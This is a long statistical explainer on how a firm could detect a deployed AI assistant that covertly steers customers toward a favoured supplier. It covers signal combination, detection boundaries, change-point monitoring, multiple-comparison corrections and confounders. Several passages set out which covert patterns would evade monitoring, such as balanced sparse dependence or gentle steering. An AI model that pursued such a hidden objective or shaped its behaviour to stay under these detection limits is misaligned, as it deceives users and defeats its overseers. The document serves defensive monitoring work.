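| 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) cites a 1973 proof that Fisher's method is optimal in large samples by one measure of efficiency. It isn't the best choice for every set of streams, though, because each common method is the most powerful one for some kind of effect, as Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017).

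Heard and Rubin-Delanchy treat each method as a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable a measurement is in a covert session with how probable it is in an ordinary one. If the streams are independent, the firm can add the logarithms of their ratios, much as it added match weights when linking bills to sessions. When all the streams follow bell curves and shift by the same amount, this sum rises and falls with the sum of the z-scores, so Stouffer's method is the best possible. Fisher's method is best for certain waiting times that become longer than expected. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy suggest it as a rule of thumb for positive quantities that the effect makes larger, which might include token counts and bills.

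Likelihood ratios also give each session its own score. If covert sessions shift a measure up by 2 standard deviations, a reading x standard deviations above normal adds 2x − 2 to the log likelihood ratio. A session that is 2 standard deviations above normal in both mentions and tokens scores 4, which multiplies the odds that it is covert by about 55. If 1 session in 1,000 is covert, that raises the probability to only 5%. At 3 standard deviations on both measures, the score is 8 and the probability is about 75%.

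Combining streams can therefore help much more with picking out individual covert sessions than the four-stream test suggested. In the next table, 1,000 of every million sessions are covert, every stream shifts by 2 standard deviations in each covert session, and the firm always sets its threshold to catch half of the covert sessions.

| Streams combined | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
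| 1 | 22,700 | 2% |
| 2 | 2,300 | 18% |
| 3 | 270 | 65% |
| 4 | 32 | 94% |
| 4, with noise correlated at 0.5 | 5,700 | 8% |

The improvement is large because the tail of a bell curve thins out very quickly. If the four streams were independent, nearly every flagged session would be covert, but with a correlation of 0.5 between streams, an investigator would read about 12 flagged sessions for each covert one. These figures are also optimistic, because the assistant might leave a clear sign in only one or two streams.

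### Evidence that exists only in the joined table

The firm can add up the z-scores of whole streams without matching individual sessions. It could compute the average number of mentions from one system and the average token count from another. It does need to join the data to check whether the same sessions are high on both measures, which is a different kind of evidence.

Suppose mentions and tokens are independent in ordinary sessions, and both rise by 2 standard deviations in covert ones. If the firm multiplies the two readings for each session, the product averages 0 in ordinary sessions and 4 in covert sessions. With 1 covert session in 1,000, the overall correlation is about 0.004. An estimated correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n when there is no true correlation, so the firm can use the earlier formula with d = 0.004, which gives about 970,000 sessions. It would need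 about 1.9 million if it instead added the z-scores of the two averages.

Counting the sessions in which both measures are more than 2 standard deviations above normal can work better. An ordinary session exceeds that level on one measure with probability 0.0228, and on both with probability 0.0228², or about 1 in 1,900. A covert session exceeds it on both with probability 0.5², or 1 in 4. An honest assistant would produce about 72 such cases in 140,000 sessions. A covert one would produce about 107, because 35 of its 140 covert sessions would also exceed the level on both measures. That difference is enough for 80% power according to the standard formula for comparing proportions.

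Part of this gain comes from counting extreme values rather than joining. Counting sessions above 2 standard deviations on one measure would take about 1.5 million sessions, compared with 3.9 million using the average. Joining then reduces the number by a further factor of 11.

The advantage depends heavily on how large the shift is within covert sessions.

| Shift in covert sessions (standard deviations) | Average of one stream | Correlation | Both measures above 2 |
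|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 million | 250 million | 510 million |
| 1 | 15 million | 15 million | 13 million |
| 2 | 3.9 million | 970,000 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 million | 190,000 | 20,000 |

Suppose a share ε of sessions is covert, and each covert session shifts two signals by δ standard deviations. Each signal's average then moves by ε × δ, and the correlation between the signals moves by about ε × δ². The correlation is a better test than either average only if δ exceeds 1, and better than the sum of the two averages only if δ exceeds about 1.4. An assistant that steers gently in many sessions would be easier to catch from its averages, which can be computed without joining the data.

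All these figures assume that sessions are independent of each other and that mentions and tokens are independent within ordinary sessions. The second assumption is probably false, because a customer who asks about the favoured supplier by name will raise both measures even if the assistant is honest. A correlation of only 0.07 within ordinary sessions would add as many sessions above both thresholds as the covert sessions do. Unless the firm knows very precisely how the two measures are related in ordinary sessions, or removes that relationship by comparing sessions with similar requests, it would need more than 140,000 sessions, and perhaps no number would be enough.

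### Where ordinary correlation fails

The threshold of 2 standard deviations was arbitrary. In *Optimal detection of weak positive latent dependence between two sequences*, Zhao, Cai and Li (2014) instead try every pair of thresholds. For each pair, they take the share of cases above both thresholds, subtract the share expected if the two measures were independent, and divide the difference by its expected variation. They keep the largest result, then shuffle one column many times, which destroys any real relationship between the measures, to find how large a result chance alone can produce.

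They designed the method for genetics, but one of their simulations is close to the firm's problem. It had 100,000 pairs of measurements. In the first column, 32 cases had a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations, too faint and rare to detect reliably from that column alone. In the second, 316 cases had a shift of about 4.8 standard deviations, and these included 28 of the 32 faint cases. At a false positive rate of 0.05, the new method detected the relationship 72% of the time. Spearman's correlation, a standard measure based on ranks, detected it only 7% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

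The strong column narrows where to look in the faint one. Similarly, if activity logs clearly showed unusual searches in 300 sessions, the firm could check whether those sessions also had slightly warmer recommendations. But Zhao, Cai and Li assume that the two columns come from independent studies. Columns from the same sessions are also related through shared innocent causes. Shuffling would destroy these relationships too, so the test would count them as evidence.

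A hidden objective could change only the relationship between streams, leaving each one looking normal. For example, the assistant might both read more and praise more in some sessions, and do less of both in others, so that neither measure looked odd by itself. Arias-Castro, Huang and Verzelen (2018) study a case like this in *Detection of Sparse Positive Dependence*, where two measures are correlated in a small share of cases and uncorrelated in the rest. In large samples, the usual covariance test becomes useless once that share falls well below 1/√n, which is 1 in 1,000 for a million sessions.

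A test for unusually small differences between the two measures still works, but only if the measures are almost perfectly correlated. With a million sessions and 1 in 10,000 affected, the researchers' formula implies that the correlation within the affected sessions would have to exceed about 0.9999. Real measurements are unlikely to be that closely correlated, so the firm would probably miss this kind of careful balancing even with perfectly joined records.

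### A few weak signals among many measurements

The firm might track 20 measures for each of 50 suppliers, or 1,000 measurements. A hidden objective might shift only 10 of them, each by 2.5 standard deviations. Stouffer's method would usually miss these shifts, since the combined z-score would average only 0.8. Looking only at the largest measurement would ignore that several were somewhat high.

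Higher criticism is a method for this situation. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops it from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin repeat this at every significance level α up to some limit and keep the largest score:

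HC = the maximum over α of √N × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where N is the number of tests. Here is an invented case with 1,000 measurements:

| Significance level | Expected by chance | Found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 62 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |

If no other level gives a higher score, HC is 3.5. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) recommends a version of HC that ignores p-values below 1/N, because a single tiny p-value can otherwise dominate the score. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 tests, this version exceeded 3.17 by chance about 5% of the time and 3.95 about 1% of the time. The invented result is therefore significant at 5% but not at 1%. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the score would have to exceed 5.03.

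A significant score means something in the collection is probably unusual, but it doesn't show which measurements are responsible. About 10 of the 21 measurements that reached the 1% level would have done so by chance. The simulated thresholds also assume that the tests are independent, but measures of the same supplier rarely are.

The firm can also apply higher criticism to sessions, using one p-value per session. One of Donoho and Jin's (2015) simulations matches the running example, with a million cases of which 1 in 1,000 shifts by 2 standard deviations. In 100 repetitions, the higher criticism scores with the shifted cases were well separated from those without them. Averaging one stream would take 3.9 million sessions to detect the same shifts with 80% power. Choosing a better test for one stream can therefore help about as much as joining a second stream.

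### The limit of detection

Donoho and Jin (2004) also describe a boundary below which no test works, building on earlier results by Yuri Ingster. Suppose a share n^(−β) of n cases is affected, where β lies between 1/2 and 1, so that a larger β means rarer cases. Each affected case shifts by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. Detection is possible if r is greater than

- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
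- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

On the first branch, affected cases are a small share of the total but still fairly numerous, and they produce a modest surplus of high values. Higher criticism can detect this surplus when a test based on the single highest value can't. Very weak shifts are easiest to detect about twice as far out as the affected cases' average, because ordinary cases become rare there even faster than affected ones do. On the second branch, so few cases are affected that testing the highest value works about as well as higher criticism.

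With a million sessions, the boundary is a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations if 1 session in 10,000 is covert, and about 3.1 if 1 in 100,000 is. Below the boundary, even a test designed using the exact size and frequency of the shift does no better than guessing in the limit of large n. The formula describes this limit, so in a real sample, power declines gradually near the boundary.

Joining streams can make a shift detectable when it is too small to detect in one stream. If the firm sums two independent measures for each session, the combined shift is √2 times as large in standard deviations. The required shift per stream falls from 2.1 to about 1.5 standard deviations in the first case and from 3.1 to about 2.2 in the second. With four independent streams, the first case would require a shift of about 1.1 in each.

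### Detecting a change over time

A hidden objective might begin on a particular day, such as when the firm installs an updated model. The firm would want to detect the change quickly, but it wouldn't know which streams the change affects.

The classic tool for one stream is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running score that rises when readings are high and never falls below zero. If the firm wants to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, it adds each reading to the score and subtracts 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 would take the score to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. Because the firm checks repeatedly, it sets the threshold by the average time between false alarms.

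With many streams, Yajun Mei proposed adding up their CUSUM scores. This works well if most streams change, but otherwise the unaffected streams contribute a lot of noise. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, reduced the noise with a mixture procedure. For every possible starting date, it computes each stream's z-score since that date, U, and adds up

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(U²/2)),

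where p₀ is a guess at the share of affected streams and negative values of U count as zero. With p₀ = 0.1, a z-score of 1 contributes only 0.06, while a z-score of 3 contributes 2.3. The sum of many small fluctuations therefore stays low.

*Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) turns each stream's CUSUM score into a p-value and applies higher criticism to all the p-values at each step. The table shows the average number of steps each method takes to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, with 100 streams and one false alarm in about 5,000 steps. The higher-criticism figures are from this paper, and the others are from Xie and Siegmund.

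| Affected streams | Mei's sum | Highest single stream | Mixture procedure | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Higher criticism is clearly faster when only a few streams change. But when Gong and colleagues ran the mixture procedure themselves, it was slightly faster for 10 affected streams, at 5.7 steps. Higher criticism's advantage for a single stream probably comes partly from the CUSUM scores, which they set up for a shift of a known size, while the mixture procedure estimates the size from the data. A simple rule based on the smallest p-value took 18.2 steps, nearly as few as higher criticism. Fisher's method took 613 steps to detect a change in one stream out of 100. With one affected stream out of 10,000, it did not detect the change within 1,000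 steps.

The firm would probably have to wait much longer than the table suggests. If it handles 10,000 sessions a day and 1 in 1,000 is covert, a stream's daily average shifts by only 0.2 of its standard deviation. With 5 of 100 streams affected, Gong and colleagues report a delay of 8.3 steps for a shift of 1 standard deviation and 44.9 steps for a shift of 0.4. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay, so at 0.2 the firm might wait about 180 days.

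*Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* (Chan, 2015) links these delays to the detection boundary. After k steps, an affected stream's z-score has grown to √k times its one-step shift, so a change becomes detectable once it has grown enough to cross the boundary. If 10 of 10,000 streams shift by 1 standard deviation, the simplest version of this theory gives a delay of about 5 steps. In simulations, Chan's method took 13.3 steps and higher criticism took 12.4. The theory applies in the limit of infinitely many streams, and even 10,000 is evidently not close to that limit.

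Streams may also react at different times. Searches would change on the first day of steering, but bills might not change until three months later. The mixture procedure tests for a single starting date, while Mei's sum allows each stream its own. When Chan simulated staggered changes of half a standard deviation, Mei's sum took 20.7 steps to detect them. Chan's method, which is usually faster, took 20.7 or 23.0, depending on its settings.

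Most of these results assume that the streams are independent. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (Tartakovsky and Spivak, 2023) develops a theory in which the streams can be dependent and their behaviour can drift over time. Its procedure needs a model of how the streams normally behave together, which the firm would have to estimate from sessions it knew to be honest.

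### When the sample-size formula is wrong

A firm that uses these formulas to plan a test may collect too little data. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, found this problem in audits for benchmark contamination. Contamination means that a model saw some of a test's questions during training, which can inflate its score. As with covert sessions, the auditor is looking for a small share of unusual cases among ordinary ones.

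The researchers trained small open models further on half of a collection of texts, so they knew which texts each model had seen. They measured the gap between the scores of seen and unseen texts in standard deviations, and used the textbook formula to calculate how many texts an audit would need for 80% power.

The calculated sample size was too small in all nine combinations of model and text that passed the validity checks. The actual power was between 1% and 74%, and the typical calculated sample was about 59% of the size needed. The gap between seen and unseen items was fairly similar in both halves of the data, so the error seems to come from the step that turns the gap into a sample size. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate in small samples and that their test was also somewhat conservative, but they did not separate the two causes.

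The approximation could fail for small samples. Suppose a model has seen a fifth of the questions, and seen questions score 4.6 standard deviations higher. At a false positive rate of 0.05, the formula gives a sample of only 8 questions. About 17% of such samples would contain no seen questions, so no test could find contamination in them.

The running example has the same problem to varying degrees. A sample of 3.9 million sessions is large enough for the formula to be accurate. For the test that counts sessions above both thresholds, a more exact calculation gives a power of about 74% with 140,000 sessions, instead of 80%. The firm would need about 155,000 sessions to reach 80%. A seemingly better test adds the two measures and counts sessions whose combined z-score exceeds 3.5. The formula gives 69,000 sessions for this test, but the true power with that many is about 67%.

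Shihab and colleagues also derive a formula for the best possible test when signals are very faint. For the cloud assistant, it gives a required sample of only about 5,200 sessions. Roughly five of these would be covert, too few for any test to reach 80% power. The formula becomes less trustworthy as a test relies more on rare, extreme sessions, because it assumes there are many of them.

To solve this, the researchers simulated the actual test. They repeatedly drew samples from the scores of items known to be seen or unseen, ran the test on each sample, and increased the sample size until the test succeeded often enough. In eight of the nine combinations, this gave sample sizes with a power of 78.5% to 92%. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80%, so the planner gave no sample size. The formula had given 22 items for that combination, which had an actual power of 1%.

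The cloud assistant's firm could do the same with its ordinary sessions, but it has no known covert sessions. It would have to create artificial ones, and its estimate of power would depend on how closely they resembled the behaviour of a model with a hidden objective.

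## How does searching many combinations produce false findings?

The sample sizes so far apply only if the firm already knows what to test, such as mentions and reading tokens for one supplier. A firm with only a vague suspicion would have to search, and a large search will turn up striking patterns even if the assistant is honest.

Suppose the joined table has 200 measures, which form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Because bills can lag behind recommendations, the firm compares each pair at 10 different time lags. The assistant may steer only some kinds of customer, so the firm repeats these comparisons in each of 100 customer segments. That makes 19.9 million tests. At a false positive rate of 0.001, about 19,900 of them would flag a relationship by chance.

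*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the probability of 8 or more on any particular day is below 1%, but the probability that at least one day has 8 or more is above 93%. Someone who notices a busy day first and then calculates its probability will get the first figure, when the second is the relevant one.

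### What it costs to correct for a search

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false finding in the whole search below 5%, the firm would require a p-value below 0.05 / 19.9 million, or about 2.5 in a billion. This raises the z-score threshold from 3.09 to about 5.85. For 80% power, the firm then needs

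n ≈ (5.85 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 44.7 / d²,

compared with 15.5 / d² for a single test at 0.001. It can therefore run nearly 20 million times as many tests with only about 2.9 times as much data, again because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly. In the running example, detecting the correlation between mentions and tokens would take about 2.8 million sessions instead of 970,000.

Geneticists face the same problem when they test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for links to a disease. According to *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)*, a Bonferroni correction may miss few real effects in studies with tens of thousands of participants, but it becomes too strict when cases are hard to collect. Methods that account for overlap between the tests offered only a modest gain in power.

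Splitting the data into segments also leaves less data for each test. With a million sessions and 100 equal segments, each test has only 10,000 sessions. If every segment contains the same small share of covert sessions, the firm would need 2.8 million sessions in each segment to detect them, or 280 million in total. But if all 1,000 covert sessions fall in one segment, they make up a tenth of it and raise its average number of mentions by 0.2 standard deviations. About 1,100 sessions from that segment would then be enough, even at the stricter threshold. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated an AI product whose answers got slightly worse on a single topic. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did.

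The correction works only if the firm counts every test, and analysts make many choices that they may not think of as tests. An analyst might try three definitions of a favourable mention, four follow-up periods for bills, two ways of treating very long sessions and two ways of treating missing values. That makes 48 versions of each test. If the versions were independent, an honest assistant would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. They overlap heavily, so the chance would be lower, but probably still well above 5%. An analyst who looks at the data first and then runs only the version that seems most sensible can have the same problem.

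Declaring the choices adds only about 19% to the amount of data needed. Counting all 48 versions of all 19.9 million tests would make 955 million tests, which raises the threshold from 5.85 to 6.46.

Results are hard to interpret later if the correction for multiple comparisons wasn't declared in advance. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) audited five open models for contamination with questions from two public tests. An alternative detector, run for comparison, flagged one of the ten model-test pairs, with a p-value of 0.017. If ten independent pairs were all uncontaminated, at least one would have a p-value that low about 16% of the time, and the result was not significant after correction. Opoku and Banahene reported that their registered plan had not specified a correction.

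### Limiting the share of false findings

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. A firm that plans to investigate every finding might accept a few false ones to miss fewer real ones. It can do this by instead limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports.

The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The firm sorts its L p-values from smallest to largest and gives the p-value at rank r a limit of q × r / L, where q is the false discovery rate it will accept. It finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here are the six smallest of ten invented p-values, with q = 5%. The other four are all above 0.15.

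| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The p-value at rank 5 is the last one within its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, so the firm reports the first five results as findings. These include the result at rank 3, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.005 for every test, and the firm would report two findings.

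The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L, which is about 2.93 for ten tests. Here it leaves only one finding. For 19.9 million tests the divisor is about 17.4, but detecting a single strong effect would take only about 14% more data than with Bonferroni.

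Tests on joined streams depend heavily on each other. Each measure belongs to 199 pairs, and with 10 lags and 100 segments it appears in 199,000 tests, so a logging fault in one column could produce thousands of findings. The false discovery rate is an average over many searches. A procedure could therefore report nothing in 19 searches of an honest assistant and 10,000 false findings in the twentieth, and still meet a 5% limit. This makes the number of findings a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

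If the assistant is honest, every finding is false. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) point out in *Measurement Under Selection* that the false discovery rate then equals the probability of reporting any finding.

### Looking at live data again and again

The firm is also likely to repeat its tests as new sessions arrive. A p-value threshold of 0.05 gives a 5% false positive rate when the firm tests once, at a time chosen in advance. An analyst who tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false positive. Further tests increase that chance.

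An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the firm may check as often as it likes. The firm can think of it as a series of bets. Suppose the assistant's daily average of favourable mentions is, in normal operation, equally likely to be above or below its usual median. The firm starts with an imaginary $1 and every day bets 20% of its money that the day will be above the median. It gains 20% when it is right and loses 20% when it is wrong. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the firm's money will average $1 however long it plays. But if mentions have risen and 60% of days are now above the old median, the money tends to grow by about 2% a day and reaches $20 after roughly 150 days.

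The firm's money is the e-process. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, define an e-value as a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 when there is nothing to find. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then gives the false alarm rate:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

At α = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the money reaches $20. If the assistant hasn't changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, the firm could plan to stop at $20 and would average more than $1, which is impossible with fair bets.

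Li tested this on a problem that the cloud assistant's firm might well have. Companies often use one AI model, called a judge, to score the answers of another. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores can change even though the product hasn't. Li therefore had the judge regularly re-score 200 fixed answers that people had already rated, so that only a change in the judge could move its scores away from the human ratings.

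Li tested 60 unchanged streams from each of two datasets. A rolling z-test at 0.05, which Li describes as the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. The e-process raised false alarms on about 3%, below the 10% its settings allowed. A classical change detector, calibrated on 60 other unchanged streams, also raised few false alarms (8% and 3%). But when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the classical detector detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process.

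E-processes don't always do better than simpler methods. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong or harmful answers while models were still producing them. A fixed threshold, calibrated on labelled examples, was about as good as e-process monitors and raised alarms earlier. One of the e-process monitors also exceeded its guaranteed false alarm rate on one model. This monitor estimated its odds from data, and Ville's inequality holds only if the odds are right. Sadhuka and colleagues' alternative, choosing the threshold from labelled examples, would need about 3,000 sessions that the firm knew to be innocent for a false alarm rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

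A calibrated threshold works well for alarms about individual sessions, since the firm has plenty of finished sessions to calibrate it on. An e-process is more useful for watching the assistant over its whole deployment, because the firm has only one deployment history.

Checking many measures still requires a correction. Li multiplied the alarm threshold by the number of e-processes, which is a form of the Bonferroni correction. With 19.9 million e-processes and a 5% overall false-alarm rate, each would have to reach about $400 million to raise an alarm. The bet described above would take about 980 days to reach that amount.

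### Shuffling the links

The z-score threshold of 5.85 is valid only if the firm's data follow a bell curve far into the tail. Token counts and bills probably don't follow one that closely, because a few enormous sessions can dominate an average. The firm can instead shuffle its own records and repeat the whole search on them. Zhao, Cai and Li used shuffling for a single pair of columns.

One correction method shuffles the token records among sessions, repeats every test and saves the largest result. After 1,000 shuffles, it reports only the results in the real table that exceed 95% of the shuffled maximums. This corrects for the number of tests and the overlap between them in one step. Confirming a single test at a significance threshold of 2.5 in a billion by shuffling would take at least 400 million shuffles.

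A complete shuffle also destroys relationships that have innocent explanations. Suppose half the sessions compare suppliers in detail, averaging 5.2 favourable mentions and 12,000 tokens, and the other half are quick questions, averaging 2.8 mentions and 4,000 tokens. Within each type, mentions and tokens are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.9 mentions and 3,000 tokens. The correlation across all sessions is still 0.64, only because detailed comparisons involve more of both. A complete shuffle reduces this to about zero. If the firm shuffles token records only between sessions of the same type, the correlation stays at about 0.64, which is the correct baseline.

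Time of day can create the same kind of pattern. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths happened in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty, so most full-time nurses there saw more deaths on duty than occurred while they were off. Shuffling deaths across the whole day would make many innocent nurses look suspicious, but shuffling them only within the same hour would keep the morning peak. The firm could likewise swap records only between sessions that share the same hour and task type.

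Shuffling within narrow groups changes less because each group has fewer sessions. If the firm divides a year's million sessions by hour of the year and by 20 task types, the average group has about six sessions, and a session that is alone in its group keeps its own record. The groups also mustn't depend on anything the assistant influences. If covert sessions run longer because the assistant reads more about its supplier, the firm would count part of the signature as normal by shuffling within bands of session length.

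Shuffling also assumes that sessions within a group are interchangeable. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this is hard to justify for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and updates alter the models' behaviour. The firm could shuffle whole customers or whole days instead of single sessions, which would preserve more of the dependence between sessions but leave fewer units to compare.

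### Decoys and held-out data

The firm can also add shuffled columns to the search as decoys. These have no real relationship to anything, so the number that pass a threshold estimates how many real columns would pass by chance. For example, if 40 of 1,000 real columns and 6 of 1,000 decoys pass, about 6 of the 40 findings are probably false.

Repantis and colleagues used decoys to study which questions Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They described each question by yes/no properties, such as whether it required several lookups, and divided the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. In the discovery set, they measured the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property. They did the same for 100 or 200 decoys, and set a threshold at which they estimated that at most 10% of the selected properties were false findings. A selected property also had to show a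 difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, in the held-out set.

One audit used 160 artificial questions about linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when it took three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% when it took one. The procedure confirmed 6 of 10 properties, but five of the six involved these long chains of lookups, so those five amount to roughly one finding. On samples from two public benchmarks, the procedure tested 7 and 41 properties and confirmed none.

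The empty results are weak evidence that there was nothing to find. In simulations with the same sample sizes, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. To reach 80% power, it needed a true difference of about 36 points in two of the audits and 46 in the third.

Decoys were also no better than an ordinary correction. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no real pattern remained. The decoy procedure still confirmed at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of these trials, depending on the audit, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg with the same held-out check. Part of the problem was the small number of decoys. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 reduced the rate of false reports in the worst audit from 8.4% to 3.7%.

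Held-out data can show how much a search inflates the differences it finds. In a separate analysis of 34 properties, one stood out with a difference of 36 percentage points in the discovery set. Its p-value would have been 0.008 if it had been the only property tested. In the held-out set, the difference was 5 points.

Holding back data for a second test doesn't reduce the total the firm needs. Suppose it runs all 19.9 million tests on one set of sessions at a threshold of 0.001, which takes 15.5 / d² sessions for 80% power. About 19,900 false candidates would pass. Testing these on new sessions with a Bonferroni correction requires a z-score of 4.56 and another 29.2 / d² sessions for 80% power. The total is 44.7 / d², the same as for correcting the whole search, but the overall power is only 64% because a real signature has to pass both tests.

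Confirmation on the held-out sessions is valid no matter how many undeclared choices the analyst made in the first set, as long as the analyst doesn't look at them until the list of candidates is final. The firm should also divide the sessions by customer or date. In a random split, the same customer's habits could appear in both sets, and a pattern that only reflects those habits could seem to be confirmed.

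### When a real correlation is innocent

A confounder is an innocent common cause that makes two measurements move together. None of these corrections removes the pattern it produces, because that pattern isn't due to chance. The pattern will usually reappear in held-out data too.

Larger samples make this problem worse. Suppose mentions and tokens have an innocent correlation of 0.01 because some customers ask for more detail. That correlation explains only one ten-thousandth of the variation in either measure, but with a million sessions its z-score would average 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, far above the corrected threshold of 5.85. The covert sessions in the running example produce a correlation of only about 0.004. With enough data, nearly every pair of measures that are even slightly related will become significant, and many innocent correlations will be stronger than the covert sessions'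 signature, so a stricter threshold would remove the signature before it removed them.

It can help to add a negative control, which is a comparison that the confounder should affect but the hidden objective should not. Li's fixed answers are one example, because a change in the judge affects them but a change in the product can't. The cloud assistant's firm could use a similar supplier that it doesn't suspect as its control. If the correlation between mentions and tokens is 0.014 for the suspected supplier and 0.010 for the control, the unexplained difference is 0.004.

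The control requires about twice as many sessions, because both correlations contain noise and the firm has to measure the difference between them. The suppliers may also differ for reasons unrelated to a hidden objective. If the firm allows for a gap of 0.002 between them, only the remaining 0.002 counts as evidence, and halving the effect quadruples the sample. Together, these two increases raise the number of sessions needed for the full search from 2.8 million to about 22 million. If the firm had to allow for a gap of 0.004, no number of sessions would be enough.

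Opoku and Banahene measured this effect in their audits. They compared each model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, since a model that had memorised a question might do better on the original wording. But rewording can also make a question harder. They cite a study in which models with no prior exposure to one benchmark scored about 21 points higher on its original questions than on paraphrases. So, as a control, they wrote new, unpublished questions and reworded those too.

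Their strict rule reports an advantage only if the gap is clearly above zero both before and after they subtract the control's gap, with an allowance of 2 percentage points for differences between the two sets. They planted a ten-point advantage in simulated audits of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with 200 published questions and 60 controls.

| Published questions | Control questions | Rule | Audits that detected the advantage |
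|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | Plain interval excludes zero | 96% |
| 200 | 60 | Strict rule | 5% |
| 200 | 200 | Strict rule | 13% |
| 800 | 200 | Strict rule | 58% |

The strict rule produced a false finding in at most 0.4% of audits where no advantage existed. However, an audit of the original size would miss nearly all ten-point effects under this rule, mostly because of uncertainty about the control. Ignoring that uncertainty in the real audits would have turned one of the ten null results into a positive finding, purely because of an odd result on 40 control questions.

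A control can also hide the effect if the objective influences the control too. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on some of the published questions. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on the original wording, relative to questions outside the training data, but also by about 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would reveal only 6 of the 25 points. Similarly, if the cloud assistant favoured both the suspected supplier and the control, perhaps because one company owns them both, subtracting the control's result would remove much of the evidence.

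### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, received a life sentence in March 2003 for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004, an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. Nobody had seen her harm a patient. Suspicion grew after a child in her care died suddenly, and investigators compared her shifts with records of deaths and resuscitations.

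*Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reproduces the figures given to the court. Across three wards in two hospitals, de Berk had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts, and 14 of the 27 suspicious incidents occurred during her shifts. If incidents were equally likely on every shift, about three would have been expected during hers. The court's statistical expert calculated that an innocent nurse would have had a 1 in 342 million chance of being present at so many.

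The expert had calculated a p-value for each ward and multiplied the three together. Multiplying p-values makes anyone who works on many wards look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get about 1 in a million, whereas Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of 0.93. Gill and colleagues got 1 in 3.8 million when they pooled the wards and kept the expert's other assumptions.

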